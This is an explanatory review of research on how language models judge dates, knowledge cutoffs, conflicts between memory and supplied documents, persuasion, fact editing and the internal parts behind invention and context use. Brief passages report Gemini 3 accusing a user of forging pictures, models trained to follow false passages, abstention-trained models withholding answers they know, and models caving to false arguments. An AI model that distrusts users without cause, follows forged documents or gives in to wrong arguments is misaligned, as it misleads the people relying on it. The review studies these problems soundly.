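| Editing weights for the stated year | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Editing weights for the tense-based year | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

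The edits to the model's weights that were meant to change its use of tense came within six years of every target year, but the model still said the current year was 2022 or 2023 when asked.

A count of exact matches understates the effect of fine-tuning on the tense-based year, which moved later but not earlier. The year stayed at 2020 for targets from 1988 to 2017, but reached 2040 for the 2041 target and 2050 for the 2058 target. However, the models fine-tuned for those two later targets often chose the wrong tense for other years. They scored 1.24 and 1.52 on a measure of how well the tenses fit the target date, where lower is better. Giving both tenses equal probability in every year would have scored 0.69.

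The internal activity of the 7-billion-parameter model helps explain why the edits don't carry over. When the researchers took the activity at the last token of the year and replaced its value along a single direction with the value from a different year, the verb tense changed to match. The model seems to look up the tense for a year much as it looks up the capital of a country. It had no such fixed route for stating the year, and the words and layers that mattered most depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

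### Stating a date and reasoning from it

A model told that it is 2041 may answer "2041" when asked for the year, yet continue "In 2035 there" with "will", as if 2035 were still in the future. It can report the date but doesn't apply it everywhere. No single stored date seems to control all of its behavior, so asking "What year is it?" is a poor test of whether a model will handle this year's news sensibly.

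The 1.7% figure comes from a very small model, however, and larger ones sometimes do better. With a date in the system prompt, Qwen3.5 27B stated the right year every time and used tenses that matched it 53.3% of the time. Size doesn't fully explain the results, because the 9-billion-weight version also stated the right year every time, but its tenses matched only 1.1% of the time. The year implied by a model's tenses can also be easier to change than the year it states. Gemma 3 4B got the tense-based year right 39.9% of the time and the stated year only 23.1%.

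Choosing the next verb is also closer to habit than reasoning. A model that writes out its reasoning could compare the date in its prompt with its cutoff and conclude that it has missed a year of news, whatever tense it would use in a short phrase. Van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test this, or whether a model with a later tense-based year is more willing to believe recent news.

### Does a model know where its knowledge ends?

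A model needs to know its own cutoff to make that comparison. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, stock prices and interest rates from 1999 to 2026. One question asks for the inflation rate in June 2023 and offers 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. In a separate prompt, the model picks a value and labels its answer as known or guessed. The measure of knowledge excludes figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's, leaving 1,340 facts. Guessing would get about 27% of those right.

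For each model, they estimated when its accuracy dropped and when it began claiming knowledge less often. For GPT-5, both happened after the third quarter of 2024, in line with its published cutoff of September 2024. Llama 3.3 70B stopped doing better than chance after the second quarter of 2021 but kept claiming knowledge until early 2023, closer to its published cutoff of December 2023. It behaved as if its knowledge extended nearly to the end of its training data, although its knowledge of these facts ended much earlier.

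GPT-5 was less reliable at reporting which individual facts it knew. It answered 76% correctly but claimed to know only 38%, and it was right about 61% of the facts it claimed not to know. Some of these denials may be reasonable, because recognizing a stock price among four options is easier than recalling it, and a model that favors one option without being sure could fairly call its answer a guess.

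Qian and colleagues also prompted models to assume an earlier date and answer as they would have then. GPT-5's claims of knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. With the date set to December 31, 2020, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then "predicted" the correct figure of $55.51. DeepSeek V3.2's claims of knowledge rose from 37% to 46% with the earlier date, again with almost no change in accuracy.

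The denials aren't really errors, because the models were told to pretend. Still, the result resembles the Stanford one in that a date in the prompt easily changes what a model reports about itself but has much less effect on the knowledge it draws on.

### Which causes have evidence?

The best-supported explanation is the years in the training data. When Van Adrichem and colleagues changed the years in the instruction data, the stated year also changed, which shows that the instruction data affects the stated year and isn't just correlated with it. The evidence that pretraining data determines the year implied by a model's verb tenses is nearly as good. But this evidence comes from small models, and it explains which year a model assumes, not why Gemini 3 accused a user of forging pictures.

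One proposed explanation for the suspicion is heavy reinforcement learning. A model trained on huge numbers of artificial tasks might learn to treat anything unusual as a test. Another is that developers train models to resist forged instructions in documents and web pages, and this might generalize to distrust of any surprising news. Both explanations fit what Gemini wrote, but no experiment supports either. In OLMo 2, the stated year hardly changed during the training stages that followed instruction tuning. This is mild evidence that those stages don't set the date, but it doesn't show whether they make a model more suspicious.

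Developers could find out which training stage causes this by testing copies of a model saved after each one. They would give every copy real news from after the cutoff along with convincing forgeries. If reinforcement learning were the cause, the model should reject much more of the real news after that stage. The forgeries would show whether the stage had made the model better at spotting fakes, an improvement worth keeping, or had made it reject everything.

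### Search, dates and the age of knowledge

Search is the remedy with the clearest successes, since it brought both Gemini 3 and ChatGPT up to date. It helps only if the system runs a search and the model treats the results as accurate.

Putting the date in the system prompt is easy, and it works better when the model was trained on such prompts. The versions of Qwen3.5 with 4, 9 and 27 billion weights always stated the date they were given. For the reasons above, this doesn't guarantee that they would use the date when judging a news report.

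A developer could also tell the model how old its knowledge is, with a message such as "Your training data end in September 2024, so you have missed 16 months of events, including elections and prizes." This gives the model a reason to expect change, which was the deciding factor in the earlier example of the new mayor. "Today is January 6, 2026" leaves the model to work out what follows from the date. Neither the Stanford study nor Qian and colleagues' tested a message about the age of the model's knowledge. The published cutoff might not be the best date to use in one. Llama 3.3's knowledge of financial facts ended ten quarters before its published cutoff, so a message based on that cutoff would make the model too confident about 2022 and 2023. Retraining on newer facts would shorten the gap between the model's knowledge and the present, but the gap would immediately start growing again.

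Both studies are from the second half of 2026, but they tested models that are smaller or older than today's leading ones. GPT-5 stops claiming knowledge at about the right quarter, and Qwen3.5 27B uses verb tenses that fit a stated date about half the time. Finding out how often the newest models still mistake real news for fiction, if they do, would require testing them on many dated news stories, with search on and off.

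## Can a model be trained to update when it should and hold firm when it should?

Developers can quite easily train a model to follow its documents more or to resist persuasion more. It is harder to teach a model to recognize which of these a situation calls for, and the methods that come closest use examples of both. Many other methods improve one behavior by making another worse, often one that their own tests don't measure.

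### Training on false passages

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used false documents to train models to follow the documents they are given. They took well-known facts from Wikidata, a public database, had GPT-4 write passages about them, and then swapped in wrong names. In one passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is American and the Bosnian politician Željko Komšić is the leader of the United States. The model has to name the head of state of Moore's country. In the preferred response, the reasoning follows the passage and leads to Komšić, while in the rejected response it follows the real facts and leads to Charles III.

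Each pair goes into the loss for direct preference optimization,

−log σ( β · log[ π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ] − β · log[ π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ] )

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, π the model in training and π_ref the model before it. Both models see the passage and the question. With β = 1 the loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the Komšić response and halves that of the Charles III response, the loss falls to 0.22. The formula has no term for whether the passage is true, and in every training pair it is false.

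Bi and colleagues' training made both models follow the passage more often, as intended. On questions about a single altered fact, Llama 2 7B gave the passage's answer 61.5% of the time before training and 92.3% after, and Qwen2 7B went from 24.0% to 74.3%. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone raised Qwen2 only to 24.8%, so the rejected responses seem to matter a great deal. A model may need to be trained away from its memorized answer as well as toward the passage's answer.

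Some of the distrust that the training removed may have been reasonable. GPT-4o, which had no such training, gave the passage's answer only 12.1% of the time, whereas newer models accepted Jeripity Venkata's single false sentences 99% of the time. Bi and colleagues made their passages by swapping names, and Xie and colleagues had found that models often ignore swaps that clash with the rest of a text. The scoring was also strict, since a response didn't count if it mentioned the original answer too.

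A model can't be trained on reports of events that haven't happened yet, but false passages can stand in for them because both contradict what the model remembers. This method risks making the model gullible, because the model never sees a contradiction it should reject and so isn't trained to recognize one. Llama's 92.3% is good for a hospital with vetted documents, but for a system that searches the open web, it suggests how often a forged page would fool the model.

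Bi and colleagues used TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, to check whether the training had harmed the models, and found changes of about two points or less on its main measure. But they gave the models no passages in that test, so it shows that the models kept their knowledge when nothing contradicted it. It could not detect gullibility, which appears only when a passage is false and the user wants the truth. Bi and colleagues' advice to make this training standard practice therefore seems premature.

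*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* trains models in the same direction but first looks for the conflict. GPT-4o splits the document into single statements, and a program keeps the ones most relevant to the question. A probe of the model's internal activity then labels each statement as agreeing or conflicting with what the model learned. The training loss is

L = (1 − λ) · L_words + λ · L_attention

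where L_words is the usual next-word loss and L_attention is the average of 1 − a, with a the attention that later words pay to the conflicting statements. The model lowers its loss by paying those statements more attention. On Bi and colleagues' single-fact questions, Llama 3.1 8B matched the passage's answer exactly 49.0% of the time without extra training, 76.7% with Context-DPO and 91.7% with this method. On Qwen3 8B, Context-DPO had almost no effect (64.2% before, 63.9% after), while the newer method reached 94.3%.

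The probe could have more valuable uses than its current one. Here, when it detects that a statement contradicts something familiar, the signal makes the model more likely to adopt the statement. A careful reader who noticed the same contradiction would check the source. A developer could just as well use the signal to start a web search or warn the user.

### Unhelpful passages and permission to abstain

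Real search results often don't address the question. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge*, trained models for that case too. They had each model answer every question ten times without a document. They counted a question as known if at least seven answers were right and as unknown if none were, and dropped the rest. They then paired 500 known and 500 unknown questions with four passages each: the original, a copy with a different answer swapped in, a random passage, and a search result that lacked the answer.

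The researchers trained the model to give the passage's answer if there was one. Otherwise, the model had to answer from memory if it knew the answer and reply "unanswerable" if it didn't. For comparison, they trained a second version to always answer. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the desired response to questions from the two datasets used in training.

| Situation | Desired response | Prompt only | Trained always to answer | Trained with abstention |
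|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, passage contradicts memory | Passage's answer | 45.4% | 82.5% | 84.9% |
| Unknown, passage has an answer | Passage's answer | 55.5% | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| Known, passage unhelpful | Remembered answer | 67.3% | 94.5% | 76.7% |
| Unknown, passage unhelpful | Abstain | 49.7% | 0.0% | 59.7% |

The third row shows the drawback. When a model that was allowed to abstain knew the answer, it still withheld it 18% of the time. On datasets it hadn't trained on, it gave its remembered answer in only 67.2% of such cases, compared with 75.4% with a prompt alone. It had learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge on familiar kinds of question, but this skill transferred poorly to unfamiliar ones.

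Whether this cost is worth paying depends on the score. Kim, Choi and colleagues use

reliability = a · (right + abstained) + (1 − a) · right

where a is the share of questions the model answers and the other terms are shares of all questions. A model with 60% right, 10% wrong and 30% abstentions scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.81. A model that answers everything and gets 70% right scores only 0.70. The formula accepts the loss of ten right answers in exchange for avoiding twenty wrong ones, which seems fair for medical questions and rather harsh for a pub quiz.

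The study also assumes that documents are always true. The researchers made the contradicting passages by inserting a different answer, so most of them must be false, yet the training rewarded models for following them. Abstention helps a model when a passage is useless, but it doesn't stop the model from following a misleading one.

### Comparing memory and document fact by fact

Pressing a model to follow its documents can also make it worse at reading them. *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the errors that Llama-style models make when a document contradicts their memory. In an overconfidence error, the model sticks to what it remembers. In an incorrect match, it gives up its own answer but takes the wrong detail from the document. The paper compares an ordinary system with two that favor the document, one through prompts and the other by changing next-word probabilities.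 The comparison uses MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps, and SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension.

| Method | MuSiQue: overconfident | MuSiQue: wrong match | SQuAD: overconfident | SQuAD: wrong match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.6% | 5.2% | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| Prompts | 9.0% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 14.1% |
| Changed probabilities | 7.3% | 14.3% | 9.0% | 16.4% |

Changing the probabilities cut the first kind of error but raised the second by more, so total errors rose on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues report an average cut of 6.65 points and an average rise of 6.42, but the figures in their table give an average cut of 6.42 and an average rise of 6.65. In a later breakdown, a rival method called COIECD reduced overconfidence errors by an average of 8.6 points and raised incorrect matches by up to 12.8.

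Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that such methods suppress memory indiscriminately, and a model needs memory to understand what it reads. Suppose a document names three people and the question is who directed a film. Knowing that one of the three is a composer helps the model choose, even if its belief about the director is out of date.

Their own method still uses the model's memory and needs no training. The model lists what it needs to know to answer, writes a short background text from memory, and extracts separate facts from it. A program finds the parts of the document closest to each fact. The model answers from those parts, judges whether the answer is reliable and complete, and brings in more of the document if it isn't. This reduced overconfidence errors by 6.8 points and incorrect matches by 1.6. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the altered version of SQuAD rose from 69.5% to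 86.3%, and on the unaltered version from 95.2% to 96.6%. The method requires several extra rounds of generation for every question.

Plain step-by-step reasoning averaged 64.8% over four datasets, against 81.9% for the full method. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's growing distrust of the conflicting document. The tests mainly reward agreement with the document, so this distrust lowers the score, though it might help a user who wants to know what is true.

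### Letting the user's intent decide

Jin and colleagues' method shifts next-word probabilities toward the document in strict mode and toward memory in truth mode, so the model has no fixed preference for either. It doesn't change the model's weights. The figures below are their results averaged within each group of three datasets, without the method and with it.

| Model | Strict mode, false document: follows it | Truth mode, false document: correct | Truth mode, true document: correct |
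|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 81.7% → 86.4% | 17.3% → 65.7% | 84.7% → 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 82.5% → 90.1% | 30.0% → 73.9% | 86.2% → 81.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.4% → 82.3% | 35.6% → 58.8% | 83.7% → 79.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 79.4% → 81.3% | 13.4% → 42.6% | 71.9% → 69.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 81.3% → 84.4% | 32.5% → 56.9% | 81.3% → 77.3% |

These models started at the figures in the middle column even though the prompt had already warned them that the document might be misleading. The last column shows that the method lowers performance by two to five points when the document is right.

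A model can only return to an answer it knows. Without any document, Mistral answered about 60% of the questions in the middle column correctly, and the method recovered 43%. Stronger settings recover more true answers when a document is misleading, but they also override more correct documents, which Jin and colleagues consider a central limitation. The program has no independent way to tell a good document from a bad one, so no setting will be right for every document.

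### Good and bad persuasion

A user who argues with a model is a different kind of source from a document. Much research on sycophancy has focused on teaching models to resist persuasion. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) also trained models to concede when the other side was right.

They generated training examples by having two small models debate trivia questions for up to four turns. The persuader argued from logic, emotion or credibility, and the listener had instructions either to accept or to resist. Because each turn had several versions, every debate grew into a tree. A reply's score was

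s(y) = correct(y) + the sum of s over all the replies that follow it

where correct(y) is 1 if the reply contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the right answer is the singer Shirley Bassey and one debater argues for Paul McCartney. A listener that insists on Bassey earns 1 point, and if two later replies also name Bassey the total is 3. A listener that switches to McCartney earns nothing, and if one later reply recovers the right answer its total is 1. Training then favors the first reply over the second. If the listener had started with McCartney, the same rule would favor giving in.

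Resistance examples were more common, so the researchers discarded some to balance the two kinds. They also trained models on each kind alone. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B, first against an adversary that argued for false answers, then on trivia before and after the challenge "I don't think so. Are you sure?"

| Training | Adopts misinformation | Accuracy before challenge | Accuracy after |
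|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accepting only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resisting only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Both | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

Training to resist does excellently in the first column and on how seldom the model changed its answer, but it left the model with an average accuracy of 43.9% before any challenge, and results varied enormously between the three training runs. Balanced training kept the original accuracy and almost removed the effect of the challenge. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad arguments, it raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%.

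The training also improved how well models worked together. Before training, when the 70B model was paired with an 8B one, the team's accuracy differed by 8.7 points depending on which model went first. After training, that gap largely disappeared, and average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.2%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that how confident the other side sounded had little effect on whether a trained model switched answers. The model switched when it gave the proposed answer a high probability and its own a low one. That is a sensible rule for trivia, where the facts don't change and a forgotten answer often seems familiar once somebody mentions it. It would work less well for news, because a model that is wrong about the date would find the old mayor more plausible than the new one and reject a correct report.

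### Learning from a Bayesian reasoner

A developer could also train a model on the output of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares this with training on the true answers, on a task where the model recommends flights after a few observations. Models trained on the program's output came close to ideal updating, while those trained on the true answers fell short.

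True answers teach a model less than the Bayesian program's recommendations do. Suppose a traveler has chosen the cheapest flight twice and then, for once, takes an expensive one. Training on the true answer rewards the model for guessing the expensive flight, which the evidence didn't support. The Bayesian program would have recommended the cheap flight, which was the better judgment even though it turned out wrong. Over many examples, a model trained on the program's output learns how much to update on each observation.

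The teacher's quality matters more than how easily a student can copy it. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), which trains models on the dialogues of Bayesian agents, also tried Llama 3.1 70B as the teacher. Llama asked the most informative question only 30% of the time in one task and 0.2% of the time in another task, about films. Its students still had the lowest validation losses because Llama was the most predictable teacher.

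The main limitation is that someone has to write the Bayesian program. This is feasible for flights because the possible preferences are few and their consequences are known. A similar program for reports about a new mayor would require data on how often each website prints false stories, which nobody has. The flight task also can't show whether a model that has learned to update about flights weighs news reports better.

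### Writing new facts into the weights

A developer can also train new facts into the model instead of relying on documents at the time of use. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this that uses invented events set between 2030 and 2035. In one, Typhoon Kael hits Japan with winds of 130 knots and causes floods in Okinawa. No current model can have learned these events in pretraining, and they contradict little that a model has already learned.

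Older tests used false versions of familiar facts, such as moving the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania. Such a change conflicts with much of what the model has learned about Britain. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on altered facts like this, it answered only 17.9% of questions about related facts correctly. It's hard to say what the right answers would be, since British football teams might or might not still play in the European Championship if Britain were in Oceania.

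In their training method, SYNAPSE, GPT-4.1 writes 6 to 15 news articles of around 1,000 words about each event. The model first learns from these articles by next-word prediction, then goes through preference training on pairs of responses. In some pairs, the preferred response reasons to the new answer, and the rejected one is outdated, invented or an unnecessary "I don't know". Other pairs answer questions about things the articles never mention, and the preferred response abstains.

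After training on 542 facts, Llama answered 73.7% of the test questions correctly. Two methods that put facts in the prompt instead of training on them averaged 63.3%. Prompting worked better for direct questions, mostly because the trained model got exact numbers such as wind speeds wrong, while training worked better for questions about an event's consequences. Adding ten relevant facts to the trained model's prompt combined both advantages.

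Those questions about consequences help measure how deeply a model holds a fact. A model that can recite "Typhoon Kael hit Japan" but doesn't infer that flood damage is likely has learned little more than the sentence. A second measure is whether the model maintains the fact when challenged with a question such as "Are you sure?" A third is whether it uses the fact in tasks that don't mention the typhoon. A model could pass the first test and fail the others, so accuracy on direct questions isn't enough to establish how firmly it believes what it has learned.

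Training a model on new facts can also weaken its existing knowledge. Training on the events alone lowered Llama's score on PopQA, a test of existing knowledge, from 33.0% to 26.8%, and its score for abstaining on unanswerable questions from 81.0% to 69.0%. Making half of the preference data general examples raised these scores to 31.1% and 83.3%. This helped OLMo 3 less. Its abstention score fell from 77.1% to 62.8% with the events alone and recovered only to 65.9% with the general examples.

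The danger is clearer in a smaller experiment, in which Zheng and colleagues taught 100 altered facts to Llama and then asked it about similar facts they hadn't altered.

| Training examples | Correct on new questions about altered facts | Correct on unaltered facts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind | 2% | 54% |
| Altered facts only | 76% | 10% |
| Unaltered facts only | 3% | 59% |
| Both | 77% | 52% |

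When trained only on altered facts, the model seems to have learned that answers in general had changed. Adding examples of answers that should stay the same corrected this without making the model worse at giving the new answers.

### One update after another

Facts can also change more than once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models*. They used a separate network that reads a document and, without ordinary training, produces an adapter, which is a small set of changes to the model's weights. The model then answers questions without seeing the document. Their benchmark, MUSE-Bench, has about 3,000 documents, each an original text followed by a correction that changes some facts and anything that depends on them. The correction changes the answers to some of the 13,000 questions, while the other answers should stay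 the same.

An adapter made from the whole text often mixed up the two versions. In an early check, the right word was the model's first choice 45.9% of the time but among its top five 71.8% of the time. The adapter had often stored the correction, but other candidates outranked it. The researchers therefore make one adapter from the old text and another from the full text, and combine them as

ΔW = α · ΔW_full + β · (ΔW_full − ΔW_old)

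The second term amplifies whatever the correction changed. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a weight that changes by 0.2 in the old adapter and 0.5 in the full one ends up changing by 0.65, while a weight that changes by 0.3 in both still changes by 0.3. Another adapter, made from the passage that best matches the question, adds details.

With Qwen3, an AI judge's average score for the answers across five datasets rose from 34.5 to 53.4. The method also preserved old answers better, scoring about 84 on questions that the correction didn't affect, compared with 74 for the plain adapter. Putting the text in the prompt still worked better. On SQuAD, for example, Qwen3 scored 76.8 with the new adapters and 91.7 with the text in the prompt.

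MUSE-Bench tests whether a model changes what it should and keeps the rest, which few other tests do. But its corrections are always valid, so a program that always accepted the latest statement on a subject would do well. Shi and colleagues are studying how to apply an update, which leaves open how to decide whether to accept it.

### What a fair test must contain

A test can't measure judgment if a model could pass it by following a fixed rule. For example, a model could get a perfect score on Bi and colleagues' questions by always copying the document. A fair test needs true and false documents, facts that the model has and hasn't learned, and some tasks that call for the document and others that call for the model's own knowledge. The table gives the right response for each of ten cases.

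| Model's memory | Document | User wants the truth | User wants the document's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Agrees | The shared answer | The shared answer |
| Correct | False | Remembered answer | Document's answer |
| Out of date | True | Document's answer | Document's answer |
| No answer | True, from a good source | Document's answer | Document's answer |
| No answer | False, with signs of forgery | Say that it is doubtful | Document's answer |

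A model that always copies the document gets eight of the ten right. On its own, that 80% average would look like decent judgment even though the model accepted every falsehood, so testers should report the results for each case separately. Jin and colleagues come fairly close to this design, since they vary both the truth of the document and the user's aim, but they don't separate outdated memories from missing ones.

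The last two rows work only if the model has some way to tell the documents apart. If true and false reports look identical and nine in ten are true, the model does best by believing them all, which makes it wrong one time in ten. The test has to include usable evidence of varying strength, such as the source, the date or a second independent report, as in the earlier example of an adviser with a known accuracy. Scoring the model's stated probabilities would show whether its confidence changes with the evidence, whereas scoring only its final answers might not.

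Testers should also include questions with no document, questions with an irrelevant one, and questions on subjects absent from training. Kim, Choi and colleagues' model lost much of its skill on new datasets, and a test of altered facts alone would have missed Llama's fall from 54% to 10%. A fact that one model has learned may be new to another, so testers have to sort the questions separately for each model. They should sort them again after training, so that they don't count a forgotten answer as a failure to hold firm.

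## Do the same parts of the model control invention and openness to new input?

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to write more inventive stories. The training might also make it more likely to accept a report that a town has a new mayor, or more likely to keep naming the old one. Either change would mean that the balance between truth and invention is tied to the balance between memory and context, so a developer who adjusts one has to check the other. If the chatbot treats the report as it did before, training can set the two balances separately.

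No direct test has settled this question. In small models, some of the parts that help with writing stories also cause factual errors. Other experiments have found internal activity that switches a model between relying on its memory and relying on its context. The best guess from this evidence is that models have one control for invention and another for openness to new input, and that the two may overlap.

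### Disabling and steering

Both kinds of experiment change a model's internal activity, the long list of numbers it computes for each word. Each layer's attention and feed-forward parts add to the numbers in this list. The attention part consists of several *heads* that work in parallel.

*Ablation* means disabling one component of a model to find out what it does. The simplest version replaces the component's contribution with zero. A less disruptive version, mean ablation, replaces the contribution with its average over many texts. If a head adds 2 to some number on average but adds 5 for the current word, mean ablation makes it add 2.

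*Steering* pushes the activity in a chosen direction instead. Researchers average the activity over two sets of texts, such as unusual stories and ordinary ones, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a steering vector v, which they add to the activity h while the model writes:

h′ = h + α · v

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it.

Neither method changes the weights, so neither directly shows what training would do. But if one component serves two purposes, training that strengthens it for one will probably affect the other, unless other weights compensate.

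### Story-writing parts and trivia

Glazer and colleagues looked for components that contribute to both stories and errors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They mean-ablated every attention head and every quarter of each feed-forward part, one at a time, and scored the resulting stories on two tests. One was CS4, with GPT-4 as the judge. The other supplies three words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", and asks for a story of at most five sentences that avoids the obvious plot at a petrol station. Its surprise score measures how far the meaning moves from each sentence to the next, so a story that jumps between unrelated subjects scores high.

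For each model, they combined the two rankings and kept the ten components whose removal hurt its stories most. Then they disabled these one by one while the model answered 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 2,000 search-engine queries from Natural Questions. As a control, they did the same with 200 random components.

Disabling several of the ten raised accuracy well beyond the range seen when random components were disabled. For example, with one head in layer 11 disabled, Llama changed its answer about the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars* from Greedo to Jabba the Hutt. The models' ability to predict ordinary text barely changed, and their answers stayed about the same length, so general damage or shorter answers can't easily explain the gains.

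The researchers then made a creativity vector from 50 pairs of stories. Both stories in a pair used the same three words, but only one prompt asked for an unusual plot. The table shows the effects of steering with this vector. They measured accuracy on TriviaQA.

| Strength (α) | Llama: correct | Llama: surprise | Qwen: correct | Qwen: surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
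| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1.5 | 47.1% | 0.049 | 38.3% | 0.077 |
| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Steering away from creativity raised accuracy by 4 points in Llama and 5 in Qwen, but lowered the surprise score by about a quarter. Steering towards creativity at the highest setting lowered Qwen's accuracy by 11 points and raised its surprise score by only 5%. At +1.5, both models were less accurate and slightly less surprising than with no steering. At these strengths, steering may be disrupting the model as well as making it more inventive.

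The same vector also raised scores on tasks that didn't involve stories. Llama's score for thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects rose from 19.3 to 28.6, and Qwen's score for listing unrelated words rose from 68.1 to 73.7.

The researchers made a hallucination vector from right and wrong trivia answers and compared it with the creativity vector. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The similarity was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. As a control, they used a vector for positive or negative sentiment in film reviews. Its similarity to the creativity vector was −0.46 in Qwen and −0.07 in Llama, and its similarity to the hallucination vector was −0.39 in Qwen and −0.13 in Llama.

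### How strong is the case for shared parts?

Glazer and colleagues report accuracy gains only for the components that beat the controls. They list corrected answers for four components in Llama and five in Qwen, which suggests that about half of the ten components in each model failed to beat the controls. If the bar were the top 5% of random components, only 0.5 of the ten would pass by chance on average, so the finding would still hold. But many of the components that matter for stories seem to have no special role in factual errors.

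The random components are also a rather weak control. The ten components were chosen for their large effect on what the model writes, while most random components probably have little effect on anything. A better control would be components that matter as much for an unrelated skill, such as translation.

Some of the corrected errors were not inventions. When asked in which decade the New Model Army was created, Qwen first answered "1645", the right year, but the scoring counted this as a hallucination. With one head disabled, it answered "1640s". Three different Qwen components each corrected the same mistake about the 2006 World Cup, which Germany hosted and Italy won. The model was probably already close to the right answer, so any of several small changes was enough to correct it. These examples were selected, so they can't show how much of the overall gain came from such cases.

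The two vectors could also be similar because they share a component for uncertainty rather than one for invention. Unusual stories contain less predictable words, and models tend to be less confident when they get trivia wrong. A vector separating confident answers from hesitant ones would have been a more useful control than sentiment, which was clearly related to creativity in Qwen.

"Creativity" here mostly means surprising stories. None of the tests required an idea to work, as a proof or a program must, so the results provide little evidence about inventive work that has to be correct.

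### A necessary conflict?

Glazer and colleagues call the trade-off structural and expect that any attempt to reduce hallucination through these components will also make the model less creative. This is plausible for a fixed change that applies to every task, but it doesn't follow that every possible model faces the same conflict.

The corrected answers are a good reason to doubt that a model must give up accuracy to be imaginative. Disabling a head can't add a fact to the weights, so Llama must already have stored the connection between the slug-like gangster and Jabba the Hutt, and the head interfered with the answer. A model that used this head for stories but not for trivia could keep both its imagination and its accuracy. The researchers propose designs that separate creative and factual modes, for instance by sending the two kinds of request through different components.

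Results from two models of similar size and design can show that a conflict exists in current systems. Showing that it is unavoidable would require an argument that covers models nobody has built yet, or at least repeated failures to remove the conflict through training.

### Choosing between memory and context

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, an early study of knowledge conflicts, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models the sentence "The capital of France is Rome" and asked for the capital. They identified "memory heads", which favored Paris, and "context heads", which favored Rome. Across eight older models, disabling context heads raised the average share of answers based on memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and disabling memory heads raised the share based on context from 50.3% to 88.8%.

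These labels depend on the input. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, ranked the heads of a small Gemma model by their effect after a single false sentence. Two of the top four had the opposite effect after a coherent false passage. The same change to one of them raised the probability of the context's answer by 13 percentage points after the sentence and lowered it by 17 after the passage.

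Combining more changes didn't always help. After a coherent false passage, the three best changes together raised the probability of the true answer from 3% to 24%, but the ten best raised it only to 14%.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a single direction instead of particular heads. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a context such as "Paris is in England", asked where Paris is, and told it either to ignore the context or to rely on it alone. After training the model on this task, they searched for a direction u in layer 16 that would switch it from one answer to the other. They could then drop the instruction and set the activity along u by hand:

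h′ = h − (u · h)u + c · u

The second term removes the activity's existing component along u, and the third adds a chosen amount c along u. The model should answer "England" at c = 6 and "France" at c = −6.

A question counted as correct only if the model gave the right answer at both settings, so a model that always copied would score zero. The model scored 83% when Minder and colleagues set only this direction, compared with 95% when they gave it written instructions. Setting the direction also worked in the ordinary chat version of Llama, which had never been trained on the task and scored 73%. They found directions with the same function in Gemma and Mistral models.

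This is the best evidence for a simple control over how much a model relies on its context. But the direction comes from the difference between two instructions, so it may control whether the model supposes the document's claims are true rather than whether it believes them.

### Copying and recalling

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, compared two sets of contexts without changing the instruction. In one set, a sentence gives a false answer to the question, such as placing Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, in the Americas. In the other, the same false answer appears in an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds. They averaged the difference in activity between the two sets over 27 kinds of fact and called the result the *arbitration vector*.

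Adding 30 times this vector at the words of the false answer made Gemma2-2B return to the remembered answer on up to 66% of PopQA questions, compared with almost none before. In a smaller model, OLMo 2 1B, the figure was only 25%. Subtracting three times the vector made models start copying from vague contexts that they had previously ignored.

Copying was easier to induce than recall. It took an intervention a tenth as strong, which worked at several places in the prompt and hardly affected fluency. Recall returned only when the researchers changed the activity at the false answer, and this made the models' text less fluent. The two interventions also worked best at different layers. In Gemma2-2B, recall was easiest to restore around layer 6 and copying was easiest to induce around layer 12.

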